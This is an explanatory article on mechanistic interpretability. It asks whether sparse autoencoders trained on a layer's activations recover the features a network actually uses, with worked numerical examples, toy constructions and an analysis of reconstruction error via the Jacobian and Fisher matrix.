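# Do the features that explain a neural network's data also explain its behaviour?

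## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so researchers in this field try to recover it by examining the network's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as the models grow.

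Researchers usually start by splitting the network's internal activity into smaller pieces, called features. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained to rebuild the activity from a few features at a time. The activity depends on both the network and the text or images it is given, so a set of features can describe the activity very well even if some of them are patterns in the input that the network doesn't use.

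### Activations and the residual stream

Most work on this problem concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately through a row of simple units called neurons. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

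*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in a way that most later work adopts. Each token has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's original vector. Each attention or MLP part multiplies this total by a weight matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the total.

A layer multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, which can respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others, so a pattern can be present in the stream without affecting that layer. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would change the coordinates but leave the network's behaviour identical. The space is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer contain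 about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Directions and neurons

If coordinates are arbitrary, the natural unit is a direction. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as linear if each feature has its own direction and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A feature's strength may still depend on the text in any nonlinear way.

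Neurons inside an MLP seem a more natural unit than residual-stream coordinates, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out those directions. Some neurons in image models respond to only one kind of thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in language models. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

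The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space with many dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. This reduces accuracy, but only a little if few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to compress synthetic features into a narrow layer and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Large language models are widely thought to do the same, but this is still a hypothesis.

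Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still got them when they tried training networks without superposition, and explained why with a small calculation. Language models are trained to lower their cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. Take a layer with one on-off neuron and text with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the network can predict that context's token with certainty, but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

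The definition of a feature remains unsettled. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions without committing to any, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the field's loose use of the term to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Here, "feature" means a candidate unit of explanation, usually a direction in activation space.

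### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose activations really are sums of a few directions out of a long list. Recovering the list from a large collection of activations is then a known problem, dictionary learning, and the SAE is a cheap way to attack it. For an activation x it computes

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a vector of offsets b, and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that ReLU does. The outcome h is a long list of numbers, one for each latent, or dictionary entry, and most of them should be zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and the decoder adds these up in the amounts given by h, plus a fixed offset c, to get the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c, and leaves the original network alone, so as to minimise

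loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

averaged over many activations. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term charges for every unit of latent activity, at a price λ that the researcher picks. The columns of D have length one, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

In this example, the three-dimensional activation x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) passes through an SAE with four latents, λ = 0.2, every encoder offset at −0.1 and no decoder offset. For brevity, each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, but in practice the SAE learns the two separately.

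| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | After offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | −1.22 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.9, 0.9, 0). Each coordinate is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error is 0.03. The latents sum to 2.8, which adds a sparsity penalty of 0.56 and brings the total loss to 0.59. Setting latent 3 to 0.1 would reduce the error by 0.01 but increase the penalty by 0.02, so the autoencoder drops the small third component. It does so even if a later layer depends on that component, because the loss includes nothing that the network computes from x.

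Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They preferred SAEs to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a strong enough algorithm could recover features that the network itself cannot access. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million latents. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. They wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computations.

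### How researchers score a dictionary

The simplest measure is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. It is 2 in the example above and was under 300 in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. A lower L0 is better, other things equal. But Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and explain nothing.

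Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the activations' total squared distance from their mean. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65 percent. This measure can overstate how good a reconstruction is. In some models, a few huge values put up to 99.9 percent of the variation along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) describe a dictionary that explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside that direction.

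Other measures are based on the network's predictions when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. One is the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is how much worse the network gets at predicting the next token. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained a standard SAE with an L0 of about 69 on the small language model GPT2-small. Splicing it in raised the loss by 0.145 from a baseline of 3.139.

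KL divergence compares the whole predicted distribution before and after the splice. If token i has probability pᵢ before and qᵢ after, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the original probabilities for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the spliced network gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the first token is the one that comes next. The loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.07.

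Ablation means removing or replacing some part of the network's activity, or of its weights, to see whether the output changes. It can be as narrow as setting one latent to zero before decoding, or as broad as zeroing a whole layer. Zeroing a whole layer often serves as a baseline. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE recovered 79 percent of the loss, meaning that splicing it into the network raised the loss by 21 percent as much as zeroing the MLP would. Even a high percentage can accompany a large rise in loss, because zeroing a layer usually damages the network severely. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE for a small chat model recovered 95 percent of the loss on chat data, but the loss still rose by 0.50, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 40 percent.

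Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model as a reader to test whether a latent makes sense. The model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages, and its accuracy is the score. This tests only the latent's inputs, so a latent that tracks a clear property of the text can score very well even if the network ignores it. Bricken and colleagues also tested outputs by having the model guess from the description which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for SAE latents and 58 percent for neurons, where chance is 50 percent.

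Dictionary size complicates all of these measures. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to base64, an encoding that turns files into strings of letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in one of 16,384. This is called feature splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. One of the three latents, for example, responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true, fine-grained features. But splitting can also happen where there are no discrete features to find. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points around a circle slightly lowered their loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter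 arc. Braun and colleagues note that the limit of splitting is a dictionary with one entry for every data point.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bricken and colleagues saw the difficulty at the outset. Activations reflect both the dataset and what the network does to it, so a dictionary learned from them mixes the two. Braun and colleagues made it a criticism of the method in May 2024. SAEs, they warned, may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the computational structure of the network, because a feature's effect on squared error needn't match its functional importance, which they define as its importance for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. (Their remedy was to train the SAE on the network's output.)

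In January 2025 two researchers at Apollo Research, where Braun also worked, gave the two kinds of feature separate names. They argued that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find the wrong kind, which they called features of the activations. These capture the statistical structure of a layer's activations, and the researchers suggested defining them as the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. To send a colleague a million activation vectors, for example, you would send a dictionary once, then for each vector a list of the active entries, their strengths and a correction for whatever is left over. The best dictionary makes the whole message as short as possible.

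Features of the model are the ones that the network's later computation uses. The suggested definition relies on a causal graph in which each feature is a node, and an edge links two features when the one in the earlier layer helps to compute the one in the later layer. The features of the model are those that make this graph as simple as possible, with few edges and a separate cluster for each job.

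The two definitions could select the same features, and much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs rests on the hope that they roughly do. The definitions don't guarantee this, because one can calculate the description length without knowing the next layer, but the graph doesn't exist without it. Both definitions are also first attempts. Bricken and colleagues had already tried using an information measure similar to description length to find good dictionaries, but they abandoned it because it generally failed to track how sparse or interpretable the features were.

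Both definitions depend on a choice of inputs. Features of the activations depend on it because different text produces different activation vectors. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs with the same design, trained on the same layer of the same chat model, one on conversations and the other on general text, mostly from the web. On conversations, the conversation-trained SAE explained 81 percent of the variance with 57 active latents, while the other explained 75 percent with 75. On general text, the SAE trained on general text explained 81 percent and the conversation-trained one 74 percent. The comparison used only one SAE per dataset, but the direction of the result is unsurprising. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without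 further assumptions.

Features of the model depend on inputs too, though this is less obvious because the weights are fixed. Researchers have to choose which inputs to use when deciding which edges in the graph matter, since an edge that carries nothing when the network reads English prose may carry a great deal when it reads Python. Braun and colleagues, for example, specify "on the training distribution".

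A regularity can exist in the data, be present in the activations, and be used by the network, but evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the next. One of Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents shows all three. In the data, a single-digit token in base64 text is never followed by another digit, because the software that cuts text into tokens merges neighbouring digits. The activations carry the distinction between digits and letters, since one latent in the 4,096-entry dictionary responds mainly to digits in base64 strings and another mainly to letters. The network also uses this distinction correctly. Through the output weights, the digit latent's direction supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent's does. If the two directions had had the same effect through the output weights, the digit latent could still have lowered the reconstruction error just as much,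 but the network would not have been using it.

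## How activations hold structure the network does not use

The two Apollo researchers argued for their distinction with four small constructions. In each one they stipulate what a network computes, so the features it uses are known, and then work out what a dictionary trained on its activations would contain. This can prove that the two kinds of feature can differ, but not how often they do in trained language models. There is some separate evidence on that.

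### A curve that the network ignores

A network that adds two numbers, x and y, could do so with four neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and likewise for y. If y equals sin x in all the data, the inputs lie on a curve, and so do the activations of the four neurons. A single number, the position along the curve, then determines all four activations. No weight in the network depends on this curve, although it could look important to someone studying the activations. Given x = 1 and y = 5, a pair far from the curve, the network still returns 6.

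An SAE trained on these activations could lower its loss by giving each stretch of the line its own latents. These latents would be accurate, and perhaps easy to interpret, but they would describe structure in the data that the network does not use.

The researchers expect real networks to be full of such patterns. Text reflects a huge number of relationships in the world, and a network of limited size can't learn to use them all. Its activations are transformations of the text, so many of the unused relationships will still be present in them. If so, fully describing a network's activations could be harder than fully describing the network.

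The problem may be smaller in language models. Training rewards a model for using any correlation that helps it predict the next token, so many of the patterns in its activations should be ones it has learned to use. But this reasoning doesn't apply to patterns that don't help prediction, or that the model is too small to exploit. A pattern may also remain after it has stopped being useful, because each layer adds to the residual stream and nothing automatically removes what earlier layers used.

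### A curve cut in the wrong places

Even when a network uses a curve, a dictionary may divide it differently from the way the network does. The researchers imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space, which an SAE with 500 latents covers in short segments, with only a few latents active at any point. The network represents the same curve with 100 directions, which its later layers use in their computations. Those layers need fine distinctions along some stretches of the curve and only coarse ones elsewhere.

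Suppose the network uses 60 of its directions for one tenth of the curve and 40 for the rest, while the SAE spaces its latents evenly. The network's segments would be slightly shorter than the SAE's in that tenth and about 11 times longer elsewhere. Few latents would match a direction the network uses, and changing the number of latents wouldn't fix this, because the network's spacing depends on what later layers do with the curve.

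SAEs do divide curves into pieces in practice. One set of latents like this, at the input to GPT2-small's first layer, tracks a token's position in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a curve in a six-dimensional space that represents the number of characters in a line of text. Ten latents divide this curve into pieces. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and combining them reconstructs the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Dividing the curve this way therefore loses little information, but an SAE with a different number of latents might well have divided it into more or fewer pieces.

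In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and found them for ages, temperatures, days of the week and other quantities that vary smoothly. They also trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, most of them active on only part of it, although a few latents could in principle have spanned it. For years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they were active for one year in each decade, and others responded to the decade itself.

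Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curves. They moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the relevant output tokens changed smoothly. This is good evidence that position on the curve affects the output. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers divide the curve into pieces of their own, so although the SAE's segments in the construction are real, the network's 100 directions remain hypothetical.

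Cutting up a curve can also use up latents that the SAE needs for other features. In a simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because one common curved feature took up most of the latents. The simulation assumes that extra latents keep lowering the loss on that feature, if only slowly. But when the researchers trained SAEs on points that varied in their distance from the centre of a circle as well as in their angle, the SAEs didn't divide the circle into ever shorter arcs, and their loss soon levelled off. Nobody knows which case is closer to real activations.

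### Blue squares

The third construction needs only four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. The network stores colour and shape in separate directions, and later layers read them separately. An SAE with four latents could also separate colour from shape, with one latent each for blue, red, square and circle. Or it could have one latent for each of the four objects. Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation perfectly, so which one training favours depends on the sparsity penalty.

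If the colour and shape directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, representing a blue square with separate "blue" and "square" latents takes one unit of activity from each. The total of two units gives a penalty of 0.4 at λ = 0.2. A single latent along the diagonal between the two directions needs only √2 units, about 1.41, for a penalty of 0.28. The SAE will therefore learn a "blue square" latent, although the network never uses that combination as a single feature.

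However, the researchers pointed out that sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. Suppose the activation holds k colours and k shapes at once. A dictionary of separate features then needs 2k active latents, while a dictionary of combinations needs k² if each combined latent is active whenever both of its parts are present.

| Colours and shapes present (k of each) | Active latents, separate features | Active latents, combinations |
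|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Above k = 2, the separate features are sparser, so a well-tuned SAE should find them. They would correctly describe a network that uses colour and shape separately, but the network might instead use the combinations because they suit what it computes next.

Two networks can have identical activations at this layer but use them differently. Suppose the next layer of one has a neuron that responds to anything blue, while the next layer of the other has a neuron that responds only when blue and square are both present. An SAE trained on either network gets the same data and learns the same dictionary, which can't match how both networks use the activations. A researcher could notice from the activations alone that they split neatly into colour and shape, as one critic suggested, but the same split would appear in the second network, which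 doesn't use it.

In a similar earlier experiment, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*) trained tiny networks to compress four features into two dimensions and then recover them. Each input paired one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, at random strengths. SAEs trained on the two-dimensional activations mostly learned directions for pairs of features, and did so most cleanly when the two strengths in a pair varied independently.

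Readers objected that the SAEs had described their data correctly, since the activations varied most along the diagonals and did not show which axes the experimenters had started from. Anders largely agreed. But the toy network's output stage reads the four original directions, because it has to recover each feature separately. The information the SAEs lacked was in the network's weights, as the Apollo researchers would predict.

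*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives some evidence of combined latents in a real language model, GPT2-small. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer. The larger SAEs contained some new features, but also latents that each closely resembled several latents from a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues then trained another SAE on the latent directions of an existing one, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This suggests that larger SAEs learn combinations. GPT2-small may well use some of these combinations as units, since an Einstein direction would be useful to a model that stores facts about Einstein.

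### One direction out of ten

The last construction concerns by-products of the network's own arithmetic. Suppose an MLP layer receives a number x between −1 and 1 and has to output x². A single ReLU neuron can't do this, because its output is flat on one side and a straight line on the other, but a sum of several can come close. Let five neurons compute ReLU(x − t) and five compute ReLU(−x − t), with t equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The output adds them up, with a weight of 0.2 for the two neurons where t = 0 and 0.4 for the other eight. At x = 0.5, three neurons are active, with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is

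0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26

which is close to the correct 0.25.

At x = −0.5, three different neurons are active and the output is 0.26 again. The next layer receives only the output, so it can't distinguish the two cases. An SAE trained on the ten neurons has to represent them differently, because it must reconstruct both activation vectors and they are at right angles.

The ten output weights define one direction in the ten-dimensional space, and the network discards everything at right angles to it. If x is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, this direction accounts for only about 16 percent of the activations' variance. The direction with the most variance separates positive x from negative x, and the network does not use it. A researcher searching for high variance or sparsity would therefore not find the direction that determines the output, but the gradient of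 the output would reveal it.

With one function, the researcher could find the direction that matters by looking at the output weights. The Apollo researchers extend the example to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. If each function needs ten neurons, each neuron must help to compute 20 functions on average. Every function still has its own ten-dimensional space with one direction that matters, but these spaces overlap, and no single row of weights shows which direction matters. An SAE would find many directions within these spaces, and each latent might look sensible because it would be active on inputs related to one function. The problem would appear only when someone tried to trace the latents' effects on the next layer and found them tangled.

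It isn't clear that trained networks literally contain 80,000 tidy ten-neuron functions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs, with too few neurons to give each pair its own. Theorists had proposed ways to pack many such computations into one layer, but the network learned a simpler, dense solution that matched none of them. This result comes from only one toy task.

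One critic also thought the by-products fairly harmless. The critic argued that the five or ten latents an SAE might learn for x² would at least be active when the network needs x². The critic added that a researcher could find x² itself in the layer's output with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. One of the Apollo researchers replied that a standard transcoder could probably do this, but with difficulty, because it would have to combine many latents to form x².

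### Giraffes and bears

The same researcher described an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the prompt to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture using only geometry. The network can draw a giraffe, but its drawing layers contain nothing specific to giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, these layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

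An SAE trained on the drawing layers' activations for prompts about many animals would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". These latents describe the requests accurately, but to understand how the network draws, a researcher needs the fifty variables. Most of those variables are active on every drawing, so a sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning them.

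A defender of SAEs replied that language models aren't like this. They do a huge number of different tasks, but only about one at a time, so even variables that are always active within a task are rarely active overall. An SAE also has to share a limited dictionary among all the tasks, so it may do better to use 50 latents for the variables for drawing animals than 1,000 for individual animals. This argument is good when the dictionary is small but weaker when it is large, since the 100-million-latent simulation shows how a single common feature might take up most of the latents. Feature splitting also suggests that SAEs use at least some of their extra capacity for finer distinctions.

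A further argument from the same researcher, which would apply even to a perfect dictionary, is that the features a network uses need not add up to its activations. SAEs assume that an activation is the sum of the features present. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) adopt this assumption openly in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, a survey of methods that work from activation data alone.

Suppose a language model has directions for a thousand animals, all lying within a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits (groups of weights that do one job) use the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the "size" direction, which they also use for houses and economies. Both directions are features of the model, but no dictionary can assign the correct values to both.

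In a two-dimensional example, size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and bear is (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6), which equals both 1 × bear and 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Adding all three terms gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation. Halving every amount corrects the total, but the dictionary then gives bear a value of 0.5, while the circuit that looks up facts about bears reads a value of 1. In a diagram of the network, that circuit would appear to get 0.5 from bear, 0.32 from size and 0.18 from furriness, although it reads only one direction. With fifty attributes, it would appear to have 51 inputs.

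Several readers answered that if a bear is just a bundle of attributes, the attributes are the real features. The model in this example can't represent a bear separately from a bear's usual size and furriness. The researcher replied that a diagram that used only attributes would still be a mess, because every circuit that looks up an animal would have fifty inputs. The same problem would probably arise even if each animal also had some random dimensions of its own, though the researcher hadn't checked this carefully.

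The researcher guessed that such cases are very common, since nothing forces different circuits to share one set of directions. No measurements support this guess. If it is right, any dictionary trained on a single layer will lack some of the model's features, however good the training.

### Whether a different breakdown matters

Critics accepted much of this but disputed how much it matters. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", a researcher still learns that the network represents colours and shapes, which is very hard to see in raw activations. The effects of the two latents on later layers should also reveal the effect of "red". And describing a computation at more than one level of detail can be useful.

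The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would justify using raw neurons. Neurons describe a layer's activations with no error, which no SAE achieves, and every feature direction is a combination of neurons. Neurons are therefore also the right features broken down differently, and anyone who traced their effects through the later layers could in theory work out the rest. But researchers turned to SAEs because neurons were so hard to understand.

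One critic answered that latents differ from neurons in readability, since people can often tell what a latent stands for and usually can't with a neuron. That is a real advantage, but a latent for a stretch of the curve y = sin x could be readable too. The network doesn't use that curve in any form, so the latent wouldn't be just another way of breaking down a feature the network does use.

Critics also responded to the wavy line by suggesting the use of information from later layers. Training a dictionary on the network's output, as Braun and colleagues did, does not encourage it to keep patterns that don't affect the output. The researchers agreed that this is the right direction, but said that by suggesting it, the critics had conceded the point. The researchers' claim was about studying each layer's activations in isolation, and they see working out the features from later computation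 as the whole task of a decomposition.

Using a second layer isn't always enough. Suppose the next layer only rotates the plane that contains the wavy line. A transcoder trained to predict the rotated points from the original ones could still use a separate latent for each stretch of the line, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every point in the plane. A reader raised this example, and the researchers agreed that standard transcoders have much the same problem as SAEs.

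The remaining disagreement is about how many of the right features a dictionary for one layer can find. It might find most of them, or a set that researchers can easily convert into the right one after looking at later layers. Or the right breakdown might depend so heavily on later computation that any dictionary learned without it is misleading. The four constructions are consistent with all these possibilities. One critic doubted that toy examples reveal much about real networks, and another objected that weights mean little without the data they act on. The researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and they left open how much of the single-layer approach could be kept.

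## What reconstruction error rewards and what it misses

An SAE can describe activations well but the network badly, partly because its training loss uses squared error, which counts a mistake of a given size equally in every direction. The network's output usually depends far more on some directions than on others. For small mistakes, a short derivation relates the squared error to the change in the output.

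### From a mistake to its effect on the output

Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation x as x + d. The reconstruction error is d·d, the squared length of d, which does not depend on d's direction.

A language model ends by giving each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The Jacobian J is a matrix with a row for every token and a column for every coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that coordinate changes, so a small mistake d in the activation changes the logits by about u = Jd.

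If token i had probability pᵢ before the mistake, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

KL = ln(Σ pᵢ exp(uᵢ)) − Σ pᵢuᵢ

When the changes are small, the terms proportional to u cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)²]

The Fisher matrix of the softmax, F, expresses this variance in matrix form. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ, so the variance equals uᵀFu, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Substituting Jd for u gives

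KL ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove an equivalent formula for any layer of a transformer.

For example, three tokens might have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A mistake that raises all three logits by 0.1 has no effect, because the softmax divides by the total, and the formula correctly gives zero. If the mistake raises only the first token's logit by 0.1, the formula gives ½ (0.7 × 0.1² − 0.07²) = 0.00105, and the exact value is 0.00104. But if it raises that logit by 3, the formula gives 0.95 and the exact value is 0.56. SAE mistakes are often large, so the formula is only a rough guide to the damage a whole reconstruction does.

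Squared error contains neither J nor F. It implicitly treats JᵀFJ as a multiple of the identity matrix, which would make every direction equally important. Wang and colleagues measured how wrong this is in GPT2-small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They used the matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity. For a typical activation, it was between 2 and 17 percent of the dimensions, or about 15 to 130 directions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, it was under 0.2 percent of 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, although this figure relies on an approximation that kept only 50 directions.

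The network may still use the other directions despite these figures. J and F change from one activation to the next, so a direction that has no effect in one sentence may matter in another. An activation can also affect predictions for later tokens through attention, and a Jacobian for the next token alone leaves out that effect.

Wang and colleagues also used the formula for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. For example, they wanted to make the model prefer "runs" to "run" without disturbing its predictions for unrelated words. Steering that gave all directions equal weight typically disturbed those predictions 1.3 times as much as steering based on the formula in GPT2-small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as much in the early and middle layers of the two larger models. The difference was not significant in the deepest layers tested in the larger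 models. Even so, the formula seems useful for changes large enough to alter what a model writes.

### One wide direction and one narrow one

To see the mismatch, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero, a wide one with variance 100 and a narrow one with variance 1. The network's logits depend only on the narrow coordinate, so the column of J for the wide coordinate is all zeros. A dictionary with room for one coordinate replaces the other with its mean.

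| Coordinate kept | Mean squared error | Explained variance | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 99% | The network makes the same prediction for every input |
| Narrow | 100 | 1% | None |

Squared error therefore favours the dictionary that loses everything the network uses.

SAEs normally have many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so the choice is rarely so stark, but the sparsity penalty pushes them the same way. If a latent points along a coordinate of size s, at right angles to the other latents, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for the positive and negative directions of each coordinate, λ is 2, and both coordinates follow a normal distribution. The SAE typically shrinks the wide coordinate by 1 unit out of about 10, and it sets the narrow one to zero about two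 thirds of the time. It still explains about 98.5 percent of the total variance, but less than half of the variance in the narrow coordinate, which determines the output.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch between squared error and the formula in *The Geometric Wall*, but didn't measure it. They studied how fast reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using 844 SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. The shape of the surface on which a layer's activations lie, including its curvature and number of dimensions, helped predict this rate. A layer can therefore be hard to reconstruct because of the shape of its activations, whether or not later layers use that shape.

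A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a reproducible dictionary either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training compute is limited, the error can seem to level off even while dictionaries trained from different random starting points match each other barely better than random dictionaries would.

An SAE with higher reconstruction error can still improve a language model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that discards the part of each activation it treats as irrelevant to prediction. With 64 active latents, its normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, a common design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. Yet splicing the new SAE into the model improved the model's next-token loss. The KL divergence from the original model was also about 4.5 times that of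 the TopK SAE. *ScopeSAE* attributes this to the spliced model giving more probability to the correct token.

This explanation may be right, but it weakens the case that the model did not use the discarded part, because removing an unused part would have left the predictions unchanged. A dictionary meant to explain a model should also reproduce the model's wrong predictions.

### A network with an easy task and a hard one

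Trained networks can develop an imbalance in variance like the one assumed in the example with two directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small MLPs to report two facts about a string of 32 bits. The easy one was the value of a particular bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 bits were noise. The networks learned to report both facts perfectly on strings they had not seen.

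Lampinen and colleagues examined the network's last hidden layer. The two features play the same role there, since the network computes each of its two outputs from the layer's activations in a single linear step. They measured how strongly the network represented each feature by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and calculating the share of variance explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. A reconstruction that omitted the hard feature entirely could therefore explain up to about 95 percent of the variance, yet leave one of the network's two outputs no more accurate than chance.

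The experimenters also checked that these patterns control the answers. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations predicted with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test string without changing the other answer, unless the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change than flipping the easy one.

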